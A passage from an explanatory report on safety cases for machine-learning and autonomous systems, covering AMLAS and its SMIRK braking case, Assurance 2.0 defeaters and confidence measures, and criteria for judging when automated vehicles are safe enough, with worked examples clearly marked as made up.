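In Stage 6, the rest of the system can compensate for the model's errors. In another example from the guidance, a detector is right in only 80% of images, so the car takes a majority vote over several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the vote is right about 94% of the time. But if a pedestrian's dark coat makes her hard to see in all five, voting barely helps.

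Paterson and colleagues' 2025 version of Stage 6 covers the computer on which the model runs in more detail. A small computer in a car may store the model's numbers less precisely than the developers' machines did, so Stage 6 includes repeating the verification on that computer.

### SMIRK, an emergency-braking system

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues in Sweden published the most detailed application of AMLAS, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They built SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulated car, and released its software, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. SMIRK isn't autonomous, because it only assists a human driver, but its detector raises the same questions as one in an autonomous system.

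The team deliberately limited the operating domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The safety case was still large because AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other outputs.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. When a collision is less than 4 seconds away, the detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Another learned model rejects images unlike the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects physically implausible results. The team had identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. It rated a miss as more severe, although a driver can still brake after a miss but has no chance to counteract sudden braking.

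AMLAS required the team to set performance limits but didn't determine what they should be. The team took most of them from earlier work.

| What the limit covers | Limit | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93% | The AMLAS pedestrian example |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | Added by the team, following other research |
| False positives within 80 metres | At most 0.1% per image | Added by the team, following other research |
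| Runs of five images | At most one miss in 99% of runs | Research on pedestrian crossings |
| Position | Within 50 centimetres | Research on pedestrian crossings |

The 80-metre range makes sense, because a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in 4 seconds. The 93% figure is harder to justify. It began as an illustration for a car approaching a crossing and was later used in the safety case for a different system on a different kind of road. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. This suggests the figure works in the simulator, but nobody derived it from a tolerable number of deaths.

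The team moved eight digital characters through 616 scenarios each, for a total of 4,928, and added 100 scenarios with spheres, cones and other shapes instead of people. It divided the data by character. The detector trained on two men and one woman, and the verification data contained a boy, a businesswoman and a male construction worker. This was a demanding test of whether the detector could recognise unfamiliar people, but it left no children in the training data. The simulator had no girls or female road workers, so the data couldn't be fully balanced. Borg and colleagues also caution that using simulated data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples. A real roadside has many more things that could resemble a person than a few basic shapes.

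The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score. The team set the cut-off at 0.448, based on the limit for false positives. With a lower cut-off, the system would detect more pedestrians but also brake more often when no one is there. The choice of cut-off therefore trades one danger against the other, and one of the team's main lessons was that everyone on a project needs to agree on such choices.

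The team also chose to count a prediction as a detection only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half the total area they cover. Under this rule, a poorly drawn box around a real pedestrian can count as a false positive, even though the car would be right to brake. Tests on single images therefore can't be used to determine whether the car behaves safely, so the team also designed tests of the whole system.

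For these tests, the team varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and angle, and the car's speed. The team reduced the 2,430 possible combinations to 25 scenarios and said these covered every pair of conditions, but pairing the six appearances with the five angles alone takes 30 scenarios. In the published list, for example, no child moves straight towards the car. The verification images include that situation, but they test only the detector by itself. The gap is a good argument for publishing everything, as the team did, because an assessor could find it with a few minutes' arithmetic.

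### Medicine and wildfires

The best-known application of AMLAS in health care is to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the hardest parts were scoping and setting safety requirements, because both the disease and the hospital setting are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the software's recommendations could contribute to them. They then turned these findings into specific requirements, including constraints on how the model learned.

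The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions lead to good outcomes. AMLAS is harder to apply to such a model because it's harder to say what counts as an error. A test image of a pedestrian has a correct label, but nobody knows how a patient would have fared on a different dose. The 2021 guidance suggested that its requirements and data stages might be the most useful for reinforcement learning, and in 2025 Paterson and colleagues still listed a proper extension as future work.

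Another application of AMLAS, to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, exposed a limit of Stage 1. After the software went into use, the team had to revisit its hazard analysis, which had missed that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have scored this as a success.

AMLAS's developers have also applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system, where the two main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one. England's National Health Service has published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* for teams to use alongside AMLAS.

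### From an accident rate to a detection rate

AMLAS is probably weakest in Stage 2, where a team has to turn a tolerable level of harm into a target for a model. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that tests of a model don't generally measure risk directly. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70, but both count the same in a simple tally of errors.

One approach is to break a safety requirement down in steps that a reviewer can check. Paterson and colleagues do this for a car that must obey stop signs. They start with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many signs the car passes, how many images it gets of each, and how far away it must detect a sign to stop comfortably. They conclude that the detector must detect a sign in 95% of the images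 taken within 80 metres of it.

They don't give figures for the earlier steps, but made-up ones show where the difficulty lies. Suppose the car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, and the acceptable rate is one missed sign per 100,000 miles, or one in 20,000 signs. The car gets 50 images of each sign and stops if the detector finds the sign in most of them.

A detector that misses 6% of images at random fails the 95% requirement, but the car would practically never miss a sign. Another detector misses only 0.1% of images, but these are all the images of one sign in every 1,000, perhaps because a branch partly covers it. This detector easily passes, yet the car would miss a sign every 5,000 miles, 20 times the acceptable rate.

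So the team needs to know how the misses cluster as well as how many there are. SMIRK partly addresses this by requiring that at least 99% of runs of five images contain no more than one miss. A detector that missed 7% of images at random would fail this requirement, because only about 96% of its runs would have at most one miss. But five images cover only half a second, and a rare kind of pedestrian whom the detector always misses could still fall within the 1% of runs where more misses are allowed.

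The last step in the stop-sign example is also doubtful. Paterson and colleagues replace the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position with a single score, mean average precision, and set a minimum of 0.90. A model can reach that score and still be weak on one of the three. They propose to justify the threshold for position by showing that any bounding box that breaches it would also put the sign more than the permitted 1.2 metres from its true position. This would show that the threshold isn't too strict, but to show that it's strict enough, they would need the converse, that any box that puts the sign more than 1.2 metres out of place breaches the threshold.

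A more promising response is to test the requirement before relying on it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest simulating a system that meets the proposed requirements and observing what happens. For example, a team could simulate a detector that misses exactly 7% of pedestrians and count the collisions. If there are too many, the requirement is too weak, even if a real detector meets it. The team should repeat the test with misses that cluster on particular people, because random misses would make almost any target look safe.

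The team can also make the system depend less on the model. AMLAS lets developers set a less strict requirement for a learned component if a conventional one backs it up. In SMIRK, an error rate of one false positive per 1,000 images would produce one every 100 seconds if the detector ran continuously at 10 images per second. But the detector runs only when the radar has found something on a collision course, so the same error rate is much less dangerous.

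Comparing a model with people avoids some of the calculation. In the 2021 guidance's retinal-scan example, a model misclassified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times on the same scans. This comparison is useful evidence, but eight specialists took the test and their performance varied, so someone has to choose which of them the model should match. Paterson and colleagues still regard the precise definition of safety metrics for machine learning as an open question.

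## Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

A team that writes a safety case for its own machine usually wants the case to succeed. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) attributes this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember whatever supports one's existing beliefs. For example, authors who have spent years on a case may dismiss a rise in failures in service because it conflicts with their calculations. The group advises authors to ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?" Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, goes further and thinks certification should try to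 show that a system is unsafe. The group worries that this could replace one bias with its opposite, and prefers cases that cover both sides.

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the American research institute SRI International, built a method around this problem. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes making the reasoning in a case more rigorous and then looking for flaws in it. SACE and AMLAS mostly set out which activities a team should carry out and what it should record. Assurance 2.0 focuses more on whether the resulting argument holds, so a team could use it alongside either of them.

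### Permitted steps and side-claims

Rushby had described assurance arguments as generally inductive. In Assurance 2.0, a step should be deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true, not just likely. To make this manageable, the method allows only five kinds of step, called blocks. The table applies them to the obstacle detector on the office delivery robot, which needs 0.55 metres to stop.

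| Block | What it does | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The detector works" becomes "The detector registers any obstacle in the robot's path at least 1 metre ahead" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Argue separately about people, furniture and boxes |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent one | Argue about a mock-up corridor instead of the real one |
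| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Derive the stopping distance from the speed, reaction time and braking |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The log shows that the detector registered the dummy in all 100 trials |

Most steps also need a side-claim, which is a claim that has to be true for the step to work. Splitting the obstacles into people, furniture and boxes is deductive only if the corridors contain nothing else, so the team has to state this and support it with evidence. The team also has to show that handling each kind separately is enough, because a detector that works on people and on boxes might still fail on a person carrying a large box. SACE covers similar gaps with separate confidence arguments.

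Early in a project, the team may have no evidence for a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here". The team can then carry on, and the unsupported claim stays in the diagram as a reminder.

Some arguments recur across assurance cases. For example, nearly every team has to argue that its tests were sound, which requires a sound procedure, a reliable way of judging the results, and proof that the team tested the software it will actually use. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to develop such an argument once, as a "theory" that others can review and reuse. A theory resembles an argument pattern but also includes the reasons for believing that the argument works. In a later summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that standards bodies should produce theories instead of guidelines.

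### Defeaters and indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater gives a reason why the evidence or reasoning may not support the claim. If the trial dummy was made of shiny plastic, for instance, it may have reflected the robot's laser better than a dark wool coat would. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that the robot hit a cleaner's bucket.

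A finished case must meet the standard of indefeasibility, an idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Suppose the team believes its robot won't hit anything on the third floor. The robot hits nothing during a month of trials, but only because the facilities manager has propped open all the glass doors. The team is right by luck, and would change its mind if it learned about the doors.

A belief is indefeasible if no credible new information would change it. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby offers a more realistic version, in which one can't imagine any such information. He treats indefeasibility as a standard for justification rather than knowledge, since certainty about the truth would require omniscience. Doubts may remain in an indefeasible case, but the team must have examined and consciously accepted them.

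### Confirmation measures

Evidence can fit a claim well and still tell us little, because it would fit the opposite claim almost as well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One way to compare these probabilities is a measure proposed by the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

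Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, around 0 for evidence that is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against it.

For example, the claim might be that the robot's detector registers every kind of obstacle in the office. The detector passes 300 trials with people, furniture and boxes. The team judges that a good detector would pass them all with probability 0.95. It puts the probability at 0.85 for a detector with a blind spot, because the blind spot is likely to be something the team never thought of testing. The measure is (0.95 − 0.85) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.06.

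Suppose the team asks a colleague from another department to spend a week trying to fool the detector, and she fails. The team puts the probability that she would fail at 0.90 for a good detector and 0.15 for a flawed one. The measure is 0.75 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.71, so her failure is much stronger evidence than the 300 trials.

If the team was 90% confident before the 300 trials, it should be about 91% confident afterwards. Someone who sees only the final figure could easily miss that the trials added just one percentage point.

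Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is a test oracle, the means of judging whether a test result is correct. The developers had validated it on the previous version of a system, and the requirements had since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero and call the evidence worthless. They are right that the evidence doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, and asking what a faulty oracle would have done is a quick way to notice that. But calling it worthless seems harsh, because a badly flawed oracle would probably have failed on the old version too. In most cases, they think it is enough to rate the measure "low", "medium" or "high", and don't recommend using numbers.

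### A defeater against the obstacle detector

The method might deal with the office's glass doors as follows, again with made-up figures. The team claims that the detector registers any obstacle in the robot's path at least 1 metre ahead. It argues this separately for people, furniture and boxes, with the side-claim that the corridors contain no other kind of obstacle.

A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim, noting that the corridors have glass doors and the scanner's laser may pass straight through them. Under the rules in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), this doubt is enough to make the side-claim count as unsupported before anyone investigates. The claim about the detector and everything above it then count as unsupported too.

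The team drives the robot at a closed door 50 times, and the scanner registers the glass in only 31 runs. The defeater is correct, so the team has to change the robot as well as the argument. It adds an ultrasonic sensor, which emits pulses of sound and detects their echo from the glass. It also adds glass doors to the argument as a fourth kind of obstacle. In 300 new approaches, the sensor registers the door at least 1 metre ahead every time. If these approaches are typical, the team can be 95% confident that the sensor misses a door less than once in 100 approaches. The team records the defeater and its answer so that the next reviewer who thinks of glass doors can see what happened.

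But sound that meets glass at a slant can bounce away from the robot. Tests show that the sensor sometimes misses a half-open door if the robot's path is more than 60 degrees from head-on. At that angle, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second moves towards the glass at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the robot weighs 40 kilograms, the energy of that motion is at most 5 joules, which the toughened glass easily withstands. The team accepts this as a residual risk. Bloomfield and colleagues would require the team to justify that decision by considering how likely such a collision is and how much harm it could do. A reviewer could still ask whether the robot might push the door into somebody on the other side.

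### The CLARISSA tools

Large cases may contain hundreds of claims, so it helps if software can trace which ones a doubt affects. The CLARISSA project, a collaboration between Honeywell, SRI, the University of Texas at Dallas and the consultancy Adelard, extended Adelard's assurance-case editor, ASCE, to do this. The software counts a claim as true only if all its lower claims and any side-claim are true. Otherwise it usually marks the claim "unsupported", because a failed argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how the team also exports a case to a logic program for automated analysis.

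The software checks only that evidence is present, so people have to judge how good the evidence is and whether a doubt matters. It also treats every step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. A case that nobody has seriously challenged can therefore look as complete on screen as one that has withstood months of challenges.

### Other ways of arguing against a case

In eliminative argumentation, the main argument starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, and the team tries to refute each reason it might be. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed the approach from a method that Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 for establishing a scientific theory by ruling out every reason it could be false. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), eliminative argumentation has a third kind of defeater, called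 undermining, for doubts about whether the evidence is reliable.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. To show that the light works, an electrician refutes the claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are faulty. But this is conclusive only if nothing else could be wrong. The electrician needs the same evidence that the list is complete as someone who argues directly that all three parts work, so arguing by refutation doesn't avoid the hardest question, which is what else could go wrong. It may still help people think of more possible faults. Assurance 2.0 generally favours positive arguments but also allows eliminative ones.

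GSN has a dialectic extension for adding challenges to a diagram. In the SCSC working group's example, a team claims to have identified all threats through structured brainstorming. A challenger objects that brainstorming isn't a good approach, and the team replies that standards recommend it. The challenger also produces a threat missing from the team's list, and the team replies that this threat is unrealistic where the system operates. The second reply is much better than the first, because a recommendation in standards doesn't show that this particular brainstorm was any good. In GSN, experts decide how a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument, whereas Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules for this.

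In 2023, the robotaxi company Waymo set out claims and counter-arguments in tables. Anyone can read a table without learning a notation. For example, a table could put "The corridors contain only people, furniture and boxes" in one column and "What about the glass doors?" in the next. But a table doesn't easily show which other claims would fail if the objection succeeded, so tables probably suit discussion better than tracking a large case.

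### Counting resolved defeaters

The number of resolved defeaters is an unreliable measure of confidence. The developers of eliminative argumentation proposed expressing confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of those identified, for example eight out of ten. The robot's team could improve that score by adding 40 implausible defeaters and refuting them in an afternoon, even though the two it hadn't resolved might be the glass doors and the stairwell.

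*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes that teams record their reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how severe its effect could be. A reviewer could then discount the silly ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own position is somewhat unclear. In 2020 they wrote that confidence should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters a team had considered and dealt with. But under the 2024 rules, a refuted defeater remains only as commentary and plays no part in the main argument. These views are compatible if assessors ignore resolved defeaters in the logical assessment but take them into account elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence from four perspectives, namely logical, probabilistic, dialectical and residual risks. Numerical confidence has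 only a supporting role. A list of resolved defeaters probably deserves some weight, but how much depends on who looked for them and how hard they tried.

### TIGARS and autonomous vehicles

The TIGARS project tried an early version of this approach on autonomous vehicles. Its partners were Adelard, City, two Japanese universities and the Japanese company Witz. *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) outlines an assurance case for a generic autonomous vehicle. The case covers how much trust the vehicle needs, whether it deserves that trust when first deployed, and whether it will continue to deserve it. The paper follows one line of argument down to the learned components that interpret sensor data.

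They concluded that the available techniques for verifying machine learning weren't mature enough to support claims about how the components behave. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, raise further doubts about proofs that tiny changes to an image won't alter a detector's result. Such a proof covers only slight variations of particular images, and nobody can list every image a car will encounter. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who covers up a stop sign.

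The project had more success with the ordinary code around the learned model. The team analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible numbers into the network. A test of the model's accuracy might well miss such faults.

The 2020 report recommends considering safety monitors, such as the scanner that could stop the office robot's motor when anything comes too close. Such a monitor works only if engineers can define a region of behaviour that is safe, still useful, and easier to assure than the learned component.

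TIGARS was better at finding gaps than at closing them, which is reasonable given that its aim was to find them. It doesn't show that a team could complete an Assurance 2.0 case for a car. Bloomfield and colleagues often left side-claims out of their outline to keep it short. A real case would need them in detail, as they noted, and working them out would be much of the difficulty.

The later *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also includes defeaters in its templates, and the project behind it ran workshops to help find them.

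### Objections and replies

A fair objection to Assurance 2.0 is that it has no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues left methods of searching for them to a separate document. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, describe the search as unstructured and sort real defeaters into seven broad categories that could serve as prompts. *CoDefeater* (2024) investigates whether language models can suggest defeaters, using a small drone's battery as one example. Both approaches could help a team find more defeaters but can't show that it has found enough. The weight of evidence raises a similar problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to general-purpose AI, points out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient weight, presumably because the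 threshold depends on the use.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards. Engineers can't prove that a list of hazards is complete either, but they still search systematically and record what they find. The comparison is fair but not very reassuring, because hazard lists are especially hard to complete for autonomous systems. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a separate team build a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. A company could set its own rule for when to stop searching, such as after two outside reviewers have each spent a week without finding anything serious, but the method provides no way to judge whether that is enough.

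The method also takes skill, because an engineer has to notice when a step isn't deductive, write the side-claim that would repair it, and estimate how a faulty system would have performed in the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that having only five blocks spares people a bewildering choice, and that reusable theories let experts do the difficult work once. By early 2020 the TIGARS partners had trained 50 engineers and had a waiting list of 200. That shows interest, but not that the engineers went on to write better cases.

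Perhaps the most serious worry is that deductive form makes a case look more certain than the evidence warrants. Making a step deductive often moves the doubt into a side-claim. "We tested people, furniture and boxes, so the detector probably registers everything" becomes deductively valid once the team adds "The corridors contain nothing else", but the team knows no more about the corridors than before. Small doubts also accumulate. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and the team is 99% confident in each, it should be only about 82% confident that all of them are true.

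Bloomfield and Rushby accept that premises, and therefore conclusions, are only plausible. In their view, deductive steps are useful because they make doubts visible. The robot example supports them, since the reviewer could attack the sentence about the corridors only because the team had written it down. But the example also supports the critics. After the team accepts the risk of slanting doors, its diagram still contains the claim that the detector registers "any obstacle", which the team knows is false. The team should narrow the claim, or at least display the exception next to it, because a busy manager may never open the list of residual risks.

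On his page at SRI, Rushby writes that logic should be used to judge the reasoning in a case, while the evidence needs methods from the theory of knowledge. In an autonomous car, much of the uncertainty is about whether learned components perceive the road correctly. Rushby proposes separating the part that builds a model of the surroundings from the part that acts on it, so that engineers could assure the second part by traditional means. For the first part, he suggests generating scenarios from a simulated world and checking whether the car's model matches that world. He calls these ideas highly speculative.

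## Deciding what counts as safe enough

A safety case can't show that a system is "acceptably safe" until someone has set the acceptance criterion. SACE assumes the criterion has already been set, but Hawkins and colleagues explain why this is hard to do for autonomous systems. People may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a person doing the same job, so matching the human accident rate may not be enough. Autonomy also brings new risks, which someone has to weigh against the accidents it prevents.

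### The main criteria

Most of the candidate criteria for "safe enough" come from railways and other older industries. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several of them and treats "safe enough" as a claim that needs an argument, not just a number.

Under the principle of **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)**, the developer keeps reducing risk until further reductions would cost too much for the benefit they bring. According to *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a paper on railway safety, a measure should usually not cost more than the improvement is worth. British law is stricter, because a company may leave out a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE also treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable for members of the public, whatever it would cost to reduce.

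Under the criterion French railways call GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), a new system must be **at least as good overall as the existing one**. Because the comparison is overall, a designer can make one part of a system worse if another part improves enough. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) words the test more strictly, requiring the new system to be better than the old one.

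The **minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** criterion starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death.

A **positive risk balance** requires automated vehicles to expose people to less risk than human driving does. A German government ethics commission recommended this in 2017, but definitions differ on which human driving to use as the baseline. An industry white paper from 2019, reviewed in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), compares the vehicles with an average driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* compares them with a human-driven, state-of-the-art car, which is harder to beat.

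ISO 26262 and the new United Nations rules use the phrase "**absence of unreasonable risk**". The white paper defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". It doesn't specify whose concepts are valid.

**The careful and competent human driver.** Britain's draft principles and the United Nations rules both rely on this standard.

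### The careful and competent driver

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered two alternatives for automated vehicles: to be as safe as a driver who never has an at-fault accident, or only to be safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on nothing beyond that. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

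A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver because, as the UK government points out, average driving includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some opponents still thought the standard too low. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding version for automated lane-keeping systems, in which the model driver is good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

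The UK government rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one, and partly because it would exceed the United Nations rules and delay vehicles that could prevent accidents. The argument about delay is reasonable if vehicles that only just meet the standard do prevent accidents, but it doesn't settle which people would be spared those accidents.

### Fewer deaths, but more among pedestrians

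Suppose cars on the city streets of a region with 10 million people kill 100 people a year, and a company proposes to replace those cars with 500,000 automated ones. Suppose also that everyone knows the death rates, though in practice establishing them takes an enormous amount of driving. All the figures in this example are made up.

| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
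| Today's drivers in today's cars | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Today's drivers in the newest cars | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Careful and competent drivers in today's cars | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Automated cars | 30 | 40 | 70 |

An analyst can estimate such totals by multiplying, for each scenario in the operating domain, how often it happens, how likely a crash is, and how bad the consequences would be. Suppose people in dark clothing cross in front of the automated cars at night 20 million times a year. If the cars hit 1 in 100,000 of them, and a tenth of those people die, this scenario causes 20 deaths a year. Other scenarios cause the other 20 pedestrian deaths. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that estimates from human crash records could be wrong, because automated cars may drive differently.

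A thermal camera would prevent 15 of the 40 pedestrian deaths. It would cost £40 per car per year, or £20 million in all, which is about £1.3 million for each death prevented. Suppose the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million.

It also matters for MEM that a million residents walk much more than the rest and rarely travel by car. They account for half of the pedestrian deaths, so their yearly risk would rise from 15 to 20 in a million.

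| Criterion | Are the cars acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Not without the camera | The camera costs less than the deaths it prevents |
| At least as good as the existing system | Yes | 70 deaths instead of 100 |
| MEM | No | The frequent walkers' risk is twice the limit of 10 in a million |
| Positive risk balance, against the average driver | Yes | 70 deaths instead of 100 |
| Positive risk balance, against the newest cars | No | 70 deaths instead of 65 |
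| Absence of unreasonable risk | Unclear | Someone must judge whether society would tolerate the shift |
| Careful and competent driver, by total deaths | Yes | 70 deaths instead of 75 |
| Britain's draft principles as a whole | Probably not | Pedestrian deaths rise by a third |

The last row differs from the one above it because the sixth draft principle requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", but it would be hard to defend a one-third rise in pedestrian deaths while occupant deaths fall by more than half.

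ALARP gives the most useful answer because it requires the company to fit the camera. With the camera, pedestrian deaths fall to 25 and total deaths to 55, so everyone is safer than before. But this result depends on the camera's price. If it cost £3,000 per car per year, each death prevented would cost £100 million, and ALARP would probably allow the company to leave it out. Without it, the frequent walkers' risk would still be well below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000.

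MEM protects the frequent walkers but doesn't account for the risk from the system being replaced. Today's cars expose these walkers to a risk of 15 in a million, which is also over the limit. An automated car could therefore lower everyone's risk and still fail MEM because the frequent walkers' risk remained over the limit.

Someone who judges safety by total deaths would point out that the cars save 30 lives a year even without the camera, and that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. An average resident's risk falls from 10 in a million to 7. This argument is strong for people who both ride and walk, but it doesn't apply to someone who never rides in a car and whose risk rises so that other people's can fall.

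Real automated cars don't necessarily produce this trade-off. The UK government cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven in the United States without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries, than human drivers would have had. One operator's figures may not apply to others, but these suggest that a developer whose cars endanger pedestrians should have to explain why it can't do better.

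### The PRAISE argument pattern

Porter and colleagues designed an argument pattern called PRAISE to make such trade-offs explicit. Its four main principles come from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the system should benefit the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: it should respect their capacity to live by their own reasons.
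- Justice: the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy should be fairly distributed.

Transparency is a supporting fifth principle. (These "4+1" ethical principles are separate from the 4+1 principles of software safety.)

The top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its purpose and setting. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. A resident who just dislikes the colour of the cars has no reasonable objection, but one who takes on extra risk for no benefit probably does.

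The team first identifies each group that benefits and what benefits it receives. For each benefit, the team must show what kind it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and how someone will monitor it. Promising a benefit isn't enough, and the paper quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The team does the same for harms, which can include anxiety, loss of privacy and loss of work as well as injuries.

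The claim about autonomy covers two kinds of control. People have physical control if they can, for example, stop or avoid a malfunctioning car. They have rational control if the system doesn't manipulate or deceive them, they can give or refuse informed consent, and the system responds to reasons they would endorse. For example, a woman riding alone at night might not want her robotaxi to pick up a drunken stag party, even if that is the most efficient route. Pedestrians can't all sign consent forms, so Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent on their behalf.

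This work produces three matrices, one each for benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy. Part of them might look like this for the automated cars without the thermal camera:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Safer, cheaper journeys | The company records where they go | Little say over the route |
| Frequent walkers who never ride | None | Deaths rise from 15 to 20 in a million | No practical way to opt out |
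| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Little choice but to retrain |
| The company | Revenue | Lawsuits and damage to its reputation | Not applicable |

The justice argument then compares the groups in three steps. The team first removes unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, nobody who bears risk for a minimal benefit may go uncompensated, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained. Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable if the team can't remove these combinations. The cars fail because the walkers and the taxi drivers get no benefit.

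With the camera, the walkers' risk falls to 12.5 in a million, so they benefit too. Someone could still call that benefit minimal and ask for more, such as lower speeds near the streets where they walk most. The taxi drivers would need meaningful compensation, perhaps paid retraining.

Next, the team checks that the system doesn't entrench inequalities. A robotaxi service might be inaccessible to disabled people, or it might displace older services so that poorer residents have to travel further for affordable transport.

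Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, try to agree on what remains. They use reflective equilibrium, a procedure the philosopher John Rawls made famous. They go back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial or legal facts, adjusting the proposal until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. For example, they might accept a robotaxi service on condition that the council publishes air-quality measurements and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed level.

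Transparency supports all of this by letting people check the claims. It covers how the machine works and how its developers made their decisions. Porter and colleagues want this information to be sufficient, truthful, relevant and clear. If the car company published only the fall from 100 deaths to 70, the information would be truthful but would leave out what pedestrians most need to know.

PRAISE is still an outline. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary robotaxi service and acknowledge that many of the measurements it needs don't exist yet. They also leave open how far to extend the list of affected people, which could include future generations or the people who mine the metals for the cars' batteries.

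### The BIG argument

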